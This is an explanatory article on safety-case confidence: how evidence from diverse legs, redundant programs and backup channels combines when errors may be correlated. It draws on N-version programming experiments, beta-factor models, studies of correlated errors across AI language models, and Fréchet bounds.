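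Multiplying the two legs' doubts is too optimistic even when the errors are independent. It gives a combined doubt of 0.8%, but the network gives 3.2%. The main reason is that the expert was already 79% confident in the claim before seeing any evidence. Each leg's figure includes that initial confidence, so multiplying them counts it twice.

In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, the doubt falls from 12% with either leg alone to 4.5% with both. They describe the association between the specification and the oracle as positive, but the probabilities they print make it negative. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle 50%, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time if they were independent, but the printed figure is 10%. With an equally large positive association, the formula gives a doubt of 9.1% with both legs. The large benefit therefore depends on errors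 that tend not to coincide.

### When good news lowers confidence

In the last row of the network's results, a successful verification raises the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%. Testing has already removed nearly all of the doubt about the software for the case where the oracle is correct. The remaining doubt comes from the case where the oracle and the specification are both wrong. In this model, software always passes verification against a wrong specification but might fail against a correct one. A pass therefore raises the probability that both are wrong from 30% to 35%.

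Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for more dramatic examples. In one, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%. Together they raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the successful verification to the testing multiplies the expert's doubt by almost 90.

This happens because the expert is almost certain that the specification is correct but gives the software only about a 1% chance of being perfect, which is an unusual combination of beliefs. Such software should nearly always fail verification against a correct specification, so a pass is about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong. The expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to 3.7% once both legs have succeeded. The expert also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle,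 which would make the clean tests worthless.

A testing leg can reduce confidence when it is the only leg. In another example, the expert is 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and expects it to be around 1 in 2,500 if the specification is correct. In 17,921 tests, such software should fail about seven times. When the tests show no failures, a broken oracle becomes a plausible explanation. The expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the claim drops to 67%.

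*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) mentions a similar effect in police line-ups. Memory is unreliable, so if enough witnesses all pick the same suspect, a corrupted process may be a better explanation than accurate memories.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in their extreme example seem unrealistic, and that their pessimistic assumptions may contribute to the effect. They show that the effect is possible but take no position on whether it occurs when experts judge real systems.

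The milder reversal requires beliefs that are less unusual. It begins when the oracle has more than about a 70% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright suggest that such a strong link may be implausible, but it could easily arise if engineers generate the oracle directly from the specification.

The effect also seems to run in only one direction. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding a supportive testing leg to a supportive verification leg lowered confidence, although in one example the gain was only from 67.018% to 67.025%. For a claim that the software is perfect, they prove that clean tests can never do harm. Perfect software passes every test, so

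$$P(S=0 \mid T) = \frac{P(S=0)}{P(T)} \geq P(S=0).$$

Simpler methods cannot produce these reversals. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), for example, treats tests and formal verification as independent sources of support, so verification still provides some confidence even if the tests provide none. This is reasonable when the legs share nothing, but the model has no variable for a specification error that also affects the test oracle.

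Adding a second leg can seem to lower confidence only because of how the confidence is calculated. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the sideclaim that the legs are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. But if the sideclaim is false, the assessor still has the testing leg. Averaging over the two cases gives at least $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95$, or about 99%.

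### Can designers keep the assumptions from failing together?

Engineers could try to choose assumptions that are less likely to fail together than independent ones would be. Bloomfield and Littlewood call this forced diversity. They would be suspicious of a claim to have achieved it with two pieces of software, but see some reason for optimism about arguments, because engineers may understand the weak points of an argument better than those of a complex system, and so be able to build a second leg that avoids them.

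The testers of the reactor's shutdown software could write their oracle from the plant's engineering requirements without seeing the formal specification. A mistake made while writing the specification would then not carry over directly into the tests, but a mistake in the engineering requirements would still affect both legs.

Independence of this kind requires more evidence. The testers would have to work out the expected result of each test without using the specification. More generally, Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that legs designed to avoid each other's weaknesses will have to assume less, and that an engineer who assumes less needs stronger evidence to reach the same confidence. This adds to what is already a lot of work. They report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code on the Paris RER railway took 100 person-years.

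The bound for two testing legs gives a rough idea of when the extra effort is worthwhile. Suppose that forced diversity halves $r$ from 1% to 0.5%:

- If $a$ is 10%, running 46 more clean tests in each leg would reduce the doubt by the same amount.
- If $a$ is 1%, it would take 693 more in each leg.

As the evidence in each leg gets stronger, more of the remaining doubt comes from shared errors.

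Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing methods by the faults they catch. MC/DC, a demanding form of unit testing used for aircraft software, is good at detecting certain classes of fault. Engineers could pair it with a static analysis that detects other classes, and develop a theory to justify that combination. The theory would need evidence, but engineers could test it on many programs and reuse it.

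Checking what the legs have in common may also be better than adding another leg. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this by adapting Littlewood and Wright's network. They add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test against, and testing begins only if the specification passes. The chance that incorrect software passes its tests falls from 33% to 13%, and confidence in software that has passed rises from 99.49% to 99.85%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the input probabilities "from the air", so the example shows only how such a check could help.

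Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make a related proposal about channels instead of legs. They consider a complex channel with a known pfd, $p_A$, and a backup so simple that it might be perfect. If the probability that the backup is imperfect is $p_B$, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most $p_A \times p_B$. This bound does not assume that the two channels fail independently.

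Assessors do not know $p_A$ or $p_B$ exactly, and their beliefs about the two are generally dependent. An assessor who learns that the complex channel is worse than expected may also lose some confidence in the simple one, especially if the same organisation built both.

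## How often do things built to be different fail together?

Nobody has measured $r$, the probability that both legs' assumptions are false, for real safety arguments. Software engineers have measured something similar by counting how often several versions of a program, which they hoped would fail on different occasions, failed together. Since 2025, several groups have done the same with AI models.

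### Some demands are harder than others

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they will fail together on 1 demand in a million.

In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains why this is usually too optimistic, even if the teams never speak to each other. Its central idea, as Littlewood and Rushby describe it, is that some demands are intrinsically harder to handle correctly than others.

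Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of demand $x$, meaning the chance that a program fails on $x$ if we pick it at random from all the programs that a team might have written. For a given demand, two separate teams' programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The operator doesn't know which demand will come next and has to average over all of them:

$$P(\text{one fails}) = E[\theta(X)], \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

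The last step is the definition of variance. The squared term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so programs from separate teams will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each program fails on a hard demand with probability 0.1, and that no program fails on the rest. One program then fails on $0.01 \times 0.1$ of demands, or 1 in 1,000. Two programs fail together on $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the demand must have been hard, so the other program's chance of failing is 1 in 10.

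The same failure rate for a single program is compatible with very different rates for a pair:

| Share of demands that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard demand | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers who know only how often each program fails cannot tell which row applies to their system, so they cannot rule out the bottom row, where the second program adds no protection.

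### When the teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both teams find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to teams that work in different ways, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail is then

$$E[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)).$$

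A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that method B in the example above also has trouble with 1% of demands. If they are the same demands as for method A, both programs fail together 1 time in 10,000. If half are the same, they fail together 1 time in 20,000. If none are the same, they never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

The covariance is negative when demands that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. Nuclear engineers hope for something like this when they build one channel to monitor temperature and another to monitor pressure.

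Even without a negative covariance, mixing methods is a good bet. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \leq \sqrt{E[\theta_A^2]\,E[\theta_B^2]},$$

so if two programs written with method A fail together as often as two written with method B, a mixed pair does at least as well on average. But the inequality doesn't show how much better it does. As Littlewood and Rushby point out, these models show that diversity helps under plausible assumptions without giving the size of the benefit for any particular system.

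### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is by Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system, to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

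Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the outputs against a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier study.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

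In the published counts, a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million. Both programs in a pair failed on about 13 per million, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

Individual pairs differed greatly from the average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Pairing them would have gained nothing over using version 8 alone. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on an input where any of the nine Virginia programs failed.

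About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification caused any of the shared faults.

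They suggested that compilers and tests may be better at catching one person's slips than misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing would make each program more reliable but leave the faults that programs have in common. A 2006 study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website fits this explanation. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), the study found that using several versions brings less benefit as the individual versions become more reliable.

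### The dispute, and a repeat with AI

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and some of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and too small a problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that their critics cited most counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. That count could miss shared failures, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

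The strongest reply to the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to the one the critics favoured, and one of them, John Kelly, helped to run it. Its researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's disputed conclusion was only that programs written for their problem did not fail independently. They accepted that programs of a few hundred lines might not represent larger systems. Voting still helped a good deal. A vote among three of their programs failed about one-eighteenth as often as a single program, and in the NASA experiment the figure was about one-thirtieth.

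Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

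A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from overruling one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the single-program failures and which almost any vote will overrule. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting was a much smaller improvement over them.

Most of the remaining failures were on one shared block of inputs. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, and the worst three-program votes also failed 419 times. The most common mistake, which different agents made in different languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. These circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle.

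A broader study had similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than programming language or prompt.

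### The beta factor

Reliability engineers who work on hardware often describe shared causes with a single number. The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, divides each channel's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from causes that disable every channel at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error that a technician repeats on each channel. The rest is independent. For two channels,

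$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

If $Q$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ is 5%, both channels fail together about 5.1 times in 100,000. Nearly all of this comes from the common-cause term, $\beta Q$. Adding a third channel lowers the figure only to 5.0 in 100,000, because in this model a shared cause always disables all the channels.

Analysts estimate $\beta$ from maintenance and failure records by working out what share of failures affected several components at once. Such failures are rare at any one plant, so analysts pool the records of many plants. When there are too few records, they can instead score the system for features such as physical separation and staff training, using a checklist like the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Typical values of $\beta$ are between 1% and 10%.

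This works fairly well for pumps and valves because there are many similar ones, and most of them wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program with the same inputs will fail together every time, so $\beta$ is 1. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, a numerical overflow shut down the rocket's active navigation unit. Ashmore and colleagues recount that the backup, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason.

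For programs that differ, $\beta$ could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In Knight and Leveson's data, a second program failed on average on about 2% of the inputs that made the first fail, but for version 8 paired with version 20 the figure was 100%. The average is also misleading for more than two programs. A $\beta$ of 2% implies that three programs would all fail on about 13 inputs per million, the same as for two, but Knight and Leveson's counts give an average of 1.1 per million for three.

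Bao, Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory developed a modified beta-factor method for software in nuclear control systems and applied it to a system that shuts down a reactor (*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, 2022). They stress that their results are demonstrations based on very limited design information and test data. Adapting the method to software is difficult because no pool of comparable failures exists. IEC 61508 says that no algorithm can combine the many factors that affect how well software avoids systematic faults.

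### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models provide much more data, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same thousands of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

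On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong.

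This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models that each err once in 10,000 questions might always make the same mistake, and the pair would still be very reliable. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so good models could give the same ones even if they have only competence in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

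$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

taking into account the probability that each model gives to each answer. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On two sets of hard questions, similarity rose with accuracy. In a preliminary check, they found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This is some evidence against an obvious explanation for the rise, the one in Eckhardt and Lee's model: as models improve, the questions they still get wrong are the ones that are hard for everybody.

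The baseline for chance treats all questions as equally hard, so some of the similarity measured at any level of accuracy must come from differences in difficulty between questions. The cause doesn't matter to an operator who wants to know how often two models will fail together.

### Do better models fail together more often?

To answer this we need the rate at which both models are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split it much as Littlewood and Miller did. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

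$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Better models have lower error rates but, on the evidence above, more similar errors. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| Error rate of each model | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 23.2% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 0.25% |

The stronger pair is wrong together far less often than the weaker pair, but assuming independence would misstate that rate by a factor of about 12 for the stronger pair and 1.5 for the weaker one. As models improve, the independence assumption can become less accurate even while the models become safer to rely on.

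In one study, choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from a different family may make more errors of its own, which would cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

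*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small benefit from choosing groups of models for their diverse origins. These groups gave identical wrong answers slightly less often than other groups of equal ability, but the difference could have been due to chance.

High correlations also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, or about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values is reduced.

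A mistake in the answer key could produce the same pattern, since it would make every model that answered correctly look wrong. In the estimation study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

### Pairs are a poor guide to larger groups

Adding more models brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

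$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. With independent errors, it should have happened less than once.

Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on many of them the other models outvoted it.

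Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question. All three are wrong on one type, and a different single model is wrong on each of the others. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they failed independently. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, not the one-eighth expected under independence. If instead all three are right on one type and a different pair is wrong on each of the others, the rates for single models and pairs stay the same, but all three are never wrong together.

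Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all failed together more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. He gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

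### What this says about the legs of an argument

Researchers can test programs and AI models on the same long list of demands and count their failures. A safety case, however, has two or three legs and concerns one system. If an assumption is false but no accident follows, the engineers may never find out.

Eckhardt and Lee's model carries over loosely if we replace demands with systems that need a safety case. Suppose that 2% of systems have some feature that engineers tend to misunderstand. For these systems, each leg's assumption is independently false half the time, and for all other systems it is true. Each assumption then has a doubt of 1%, but both are false for 0.5% of systems, which is fifty times what we would expect if they were independent across all systems. The example of a strong proof leg and a strong testing leg had the same $r$, which left a doubt of about 0.5%. So $r$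 can be this large even when two teams work separately and competently, because some systems are harder to understand than others.

The experiments also show that keeping people apart is weak evidence for the sideclaim that two legs are independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written at two universities some 3,000 miles apart shared faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are likewise weak evidence that AI models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public data. It adds that however many models are used, they still check software against a specification that none of them wrote or can question.

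But none of these measurements can give $r$ for a particular safety case. The correlation between two models depends on the questions as well as the models. For the same 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Nobody knows which set of questions resembles the judgements in a reactor's safety case.

The legs of an argument may also differ from each other more than the programs did. Knight and Leveson's students all did the same task, whereas testing and mathematical proof are different activities. Legs that differ in this way are closer to Littlewood and Miller's model, in which the covariance can be negative, though a shared mistake about what the plant needs could still make it large and positive. The experiments don't show which of these is the case.

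The missing data would be hard to collect. To be 95% confident that $r$ is below 1%, an analyst would need about 300 comparable two-legged cases in which the two assumptions were never both false, and someone would have to establish whether each assumption was true in every case. Programs are far easier to test, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Showing with 99% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million demands would take about 4.6 million tests of the pair without a joint failure. Anyone with those results could use them directly instead of assuming independence.

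## Can joint failure be bounded when independence cannot be shown?

Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence in each of two claims but doesn't know how errors in them are related. If the safety case needs both claims to be true, confidence in the case is at least 80%, because the two 10% doubts add up to at most 20%. If either claim would be enough, confidence is at least 90%, because the first claim alone gives 90% and the second can't lower it.

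These are examples of the Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For $n$ claims with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they are

$$\max\Big(0, \sum c_i - (n-1)\Big) \leq P(\text{all true}) \leq \min(c_i),$$

$$\max(c_i) \leq P(\text{at least one true}) \leq \min\Big(1, \sum c_i\Big).$$

The bounds hold however the claims depend on each other. For two claims at 90%, they give:

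| What the argument needs | Worst case | If independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Either claim true | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Assuming independence is fairly safe in the top row, where the argument needs both claims, because it gives almost the worst-case doubt. In the bottom row, where the argument needs only one of them, it gives a doubt of 1% when the real doubt could be 10%. A shared cause makes errors coincide, which reduces doubt in the top row and increases it in the bottom row.

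*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which describes a method for estimating whether an AI agent has done its task correctly, assumes independence in a setting where that assumption is safer. A language model splits a claim about a bug fix into two subclaims that must both be true: the agent has resolved the bug, and it has introduced no new defects. The method treats them as independent, given the record of what the agent did. If the agent misunderstood the program, both subclaims are more likely to be false, but multiplying the two confidences would then give a figure that is too low, which errs on the side of caution.

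### One set of subclaims, six answers

Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to the same example, in which three subclaims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | Calculation | Dependence assumed | When it applies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | None | Every subclaim must be true | 55% |
| Product of confidences | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | Subclaims are independent | Every subclaim must be true | 61.2% |
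| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | Assessor states it at each step | Each step relies on the ones before | 76.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | Cases do not overlap | Each subclaim covers a different case | 86.5% |
| Best single leg | Largest of the three | Legs overlap completely (the worst case) | Any one leg is enough | 90% |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | Doubts are independent | Any one leg is enough | 99.7% |

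The conditional chain also needs the probability that each later subclaim is true if the earlier ones are. Here that is 89% for the second subclaim and 95% for the third. This rule suits a sequence of steps, such as detecting a problem with an AI system and then taking it offline, and it is exact if the conditional probabilities are right.

In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an assessor attributes 60% of the risk to one hazard alone, 30% to a second hazard alone and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three cases, weighted by these shares of the risk, give 90.5% overall. (The terms printed in the paper swap two of the confidences, which would give a lower figure.) The assessor has to supply the weights, and the average applies each confidence only within its own case. The sideclaim is that the cases do not overlap and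 leave nothing out.

Multiplying the doubts treats each leg as ruling out some of the ways the claim could be false. The first leg rules out 90% of them, weighted by likelihood. An independent second leg rules out 85% of what is left, and a third rules out 80% of what then remains, leaving a doubt of 0.3%.

Across the table, the doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. Better inputs make less difference. If the assessor halves the doubt about every subclaim, the confidence given by the sum of doubts rises from 55% to 77.5%, still far below 99.7%.

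Much of the range comes from how the subclaims support the claim. If all three must be true, the Fréchet bounds put the confidence between 55% and 80%. If each covers a separate case, the confidence is a weighted average of theirs, which is between 80% and 90% whatever the weights. If any one of them is enough, the confidence is between 90% and 100%. So before asking whether the subclaims are independent, an assessor has to decide what would happen to the claim if one of them were false.

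In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby treated every subclaim as necessary and multiplied the confidences, or added the doubts to be more cautious. With twenty pieces of evidence at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 36% confidence and adding the doubts gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the resulting confidence always falls towards the top of an argument and hardly depends on the argument's structure. They still find both rules useful as a warning that some subclaim may need more work.

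Their logical check still requires every subclaim to be true, even where one leg is enough under the numerical rule. The two are compatible because an assessor can accept both legs and still allow for the chance that one is wrong. But the doubts should be multiplied only if each leg addresses the whole claim. If testing covers one half of a program and static analysis the other, an error in either leg leaves half the program unchecked.

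### What if the legs are not independent?

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers use testing and static analysis to support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Such code might be a debugging routine that engineers have disabled but a fault could reactivate. The tests cover slightly less of the program than the engineers wanted, so they add static analysis.

Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Multiplying that by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that they are independent reduces it to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this as showing that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

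But 89.5% is lower than the confidence from testing alone. Under this rule, a second leg of this strength would help only if the assessor were more than 95.5% confident in the sideclaim.

If the assessor instead falls back on testing when the legs are not independent, the confidence is $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.9905$. The doubt is 0.95%, nearly twice the 0.5% it would be if independence were certain. Slightly more than half of the doubt comes from the 10% chance that the legs are not independent.

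The 89.5% figure is a valid lower bound, but there is no reason to use it when testing alone already gives 95%. The fall-back figure of 99.05% is easier to defend, but it assumes that testing still deserves 95% confidence when independence fails. That may be false. If the engineers have misunderstood how the program loads some of its code, they may have made the same mistake in both legs, and each leg deserves less confidence than usual.

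Suppose confidence in each leg is only 70% when independence fails, and that if one leg fails in that case, the other does too. If overall confidence in the legs is still 95% and 90%, the combined confidence is about 96.8%. By the Fréchet bound, it cannot be below 95%, however strongly the legs depend on each other. An assessor could reasonably report 99.05% as an estimate and 95% as a lower bound that requires no assumption about dependence.

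Multiplying is right, however, for a sideclaim on which both legs depend. If both legs examined an older version of the program than the one now installed, for example, neither supports the claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagram, the sideclaim is that the two legs are "enough", which could cover this condition as well as independence. An assessor can separate the two. With 99% confidence that the legs examined the right version, the combined figure becomes $0.99 \times 0.9905$, or 98.1%. The same factor reduces confidence from testing alone to 94.05%, so the second leg still helps.

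Dependence matters even more when the legs are weak. Two legs with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but if their dependence is unknown, the combined figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who don't know how their subclaims are related to try the alternatives, and to investigate further if the choice makes a significant difference.

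### A backup that might be perfect

For channels, Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate even though the channels may not fail independently. The main protection system at Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might be able to claim that it has no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby describe such a channel as "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails to do what safety requires, however many demands it faces. (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better and can add separately.)

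Let $p_A$ be the pfd of the main channel and $p_B$ the probability that the backup is imperfect. The reactor shuts down if the main channel works or the backup is perfect, so it can fail to shut down only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \leq P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect})\,P(B \text{ imperfect}) = p_A\,p_B.$$

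The last step works because the backup's imperfection is a property of its design, and the design is the same for every demand. So learning that the backup is imperfect gives no information about whether the next demand will be hard for the main channel.

An assessor can't multiply two pfds to get the probability that both channels fail, because the same demands may be difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller's covariance term measures this effect. Imperfection does not vary from demand to demand, so its covariance with difficulty is zero.

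A backup channel's probability of imperfection can give a much tighter bound on joint failure than an equal probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose the main channel has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. If the backup has a pfd of 1 in 100, the two could still fail together on 1 demand in 1,000, because the backup might fail on every demand where the main channel fails. If the backup instead has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on joint failure is 1 in 100,000.

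This bound of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the backup never fails and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the bound for this plant is only 1 in 1,000. We would therefore not expect one joint failure in every 100,000 demands at the plant, as we would if 1 in 100,000 were its pfd.

Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible to assess the probability of imperfection at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

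*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended this approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose pfd may be tiny instead of exactly zero. If that pfd is at most $\epsilon$, the relaxation adds at most $\epsilon$ to the bound.

### Dependence in the assessor's beliefs

The bound $p_A\,p_B$ assumes that the assessor knows both numbers. An assessor who is unsure of them needs the average of their product, which is larger than the product of their averages if bad news about one channel is also bad news about the other. Suppose an assessor has a 10% doubt about the competence of the organisation that built both channels:

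| Organisation | Probability | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | $p_A\,p_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Not competent | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average | | 1.09 in 1,000 | 1.09 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

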